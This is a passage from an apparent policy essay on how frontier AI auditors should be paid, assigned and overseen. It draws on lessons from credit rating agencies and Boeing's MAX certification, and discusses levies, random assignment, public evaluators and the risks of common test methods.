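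Disclosing who paid for ratings would have achieved little by itself before 2008, because investors could already find out that issuers did. They would have learned more from a list of every agency an issuer had approached and what each had said. Separating auditing from consulting would have changed more at Boeing, where some representatives helped develop technical proposals and then approved them. An independent lead would at least have reviewed the four-second assumption without having worked on a design that depended on it.

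Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials. It could catch an auditor who repeatedly accepted weak evidence, but only if it could see the confidential material behind each report.

### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

These safeguards still leave developers paying their auditors, so Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. They list funding from insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and large business customers, but recommend none because the evidence is limited.

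Having customers pay auditors would repeat a problem with investor-paid ratings. A hospital or bank that wants to use a new model may prefer an auditor who approves it, just as some bond investors benefit from generous ratings. A levy would avoid this. At 0.1% of AI development spending, it would raise at least $10 million over three years from each developer large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. Six such developers would pay at least $20 million a year in total. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute at £66 million.

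Pooling the money for audits would not stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, so an outside body would have to assign them, preferably at random from those with the right skills. An assigned auditor could still be wrong, but developers could no longer skew results in their favour by choosing who audits them.

Gujarat's system combined random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, and an AI version would probably need all three. The FRONTIER Act already contains parts of such a system. It would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and would let the under secretary order a second assessment to test the first. Congress could extend the fee to pay for audits and let the under secretary choose the second verifier. The first verifier would then know that one it had no connection to might repeat its work.

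Developers could reasonably object to showing their most valuable secrets to an auditor they did not choose. They might also be assigned a cybersecurity specialist when the main danger is biological. To prevent such mismatches, the assigning body could keep a separate list of auditors for each speciality. To protect secrets, it could screen auditors for security and rule on developers' objections itself. This would slow some audits, but giving developers a veto would let them exclude strict auditors by citing security.

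The body that assigns auditors remains a risk because developers that pay the levy will lobby it. Auditors with guaranteed work may also stop improving, so random assignment needs a way to remove bad ones. That is difficult when it takes years to find out whether a judgment was right.

Assigning rating agencies to deals, instead of letting arrangers choose them, would have addressed more of the problems investigators found in the agencies' files than any other proposal. S&P would have had no reason to loosen a standard after losing a deal to Moody's, and an arranger could not have threatened to take its next deal elsewhere. But S&P would still have badly underestimated how likely mortgage securities were to fail together.

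Outsiders would have struggled to match Boeing engineers' knowledge of the aircraft. The FAA could instead have chosen representatives from among Boeing's employees and protected their pay and promotion, which would have gone further than the older system. The representative who approved the 2013 plan to play down MCAS might then have been more willing to tell the agency about it.

### Public evaluators

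Developers neither pay nor choose government evaluators, provided the law guarantees the evaluators access. The usual objection that governments lack the expertise is weaker than it was, since Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. They say its US counterpart has far fewer resources, however. King points out that the US centre also has no legal authority to regulate, and would prefer it to supply test methods while other officials handle licences and enforcement.

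Political pressure is the more serious objection. An official who reports that a national champion's model is unsafe may face pressure from a minister who wants it released. FAA managers overruled their own specialists even though Boeing did not pay the managers' salaries. Letting specialists publish their findings before managers decide would partly address this problem. Managers could still approve the product, but they would have to explain why.

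Before 2008, issuers would have found public staff harder to influence, and the FAA's own experts formally objected to the MAX's rudder cables. But neither case suggests that public employment would have corrected the central forecasting errors. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also thought a steep nationwide fall in house prices unlikely, and the assumed four-second pilot reaction time came from the FAA's own guidance.

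### Common methods and common mistakes

Better science would address these errors more directly than a new source of money for auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments, philanthropists and developers fund research into auditing methods, along with early trials of more demanding audits. But a better method helps only if auditors adopt it, and commercial worries helped delay S&P's stricter mortgage model.

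The two goals can also conflict. If every auditor uses the same government-approved tests, their results will differ less and developers will gain less by shopping around. But if the tests share a flaw, every auditor will miss the same danger. Suppose two honest auditors each have a typical error of s. If common methods raise the correlation between their errors from zero to 0.75, the gain from shopping around halves. But the typical error of a regulator that averages both results rises from 0.71s to 0.94s, which is only slightly better than relying on one auditor.

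If a regulator assigned the auditors, developers could not shop for a favorable one, so the auditors would not all need to use the same methods. The regulator could require a few common tests, so that outsiders can compare developers, and have each auditor add its own. It could also pay a separate team to challenge the assumptions that all the auditors share. At S&P, such a team could have asked what would happen if all the mortgage tranches failed together.
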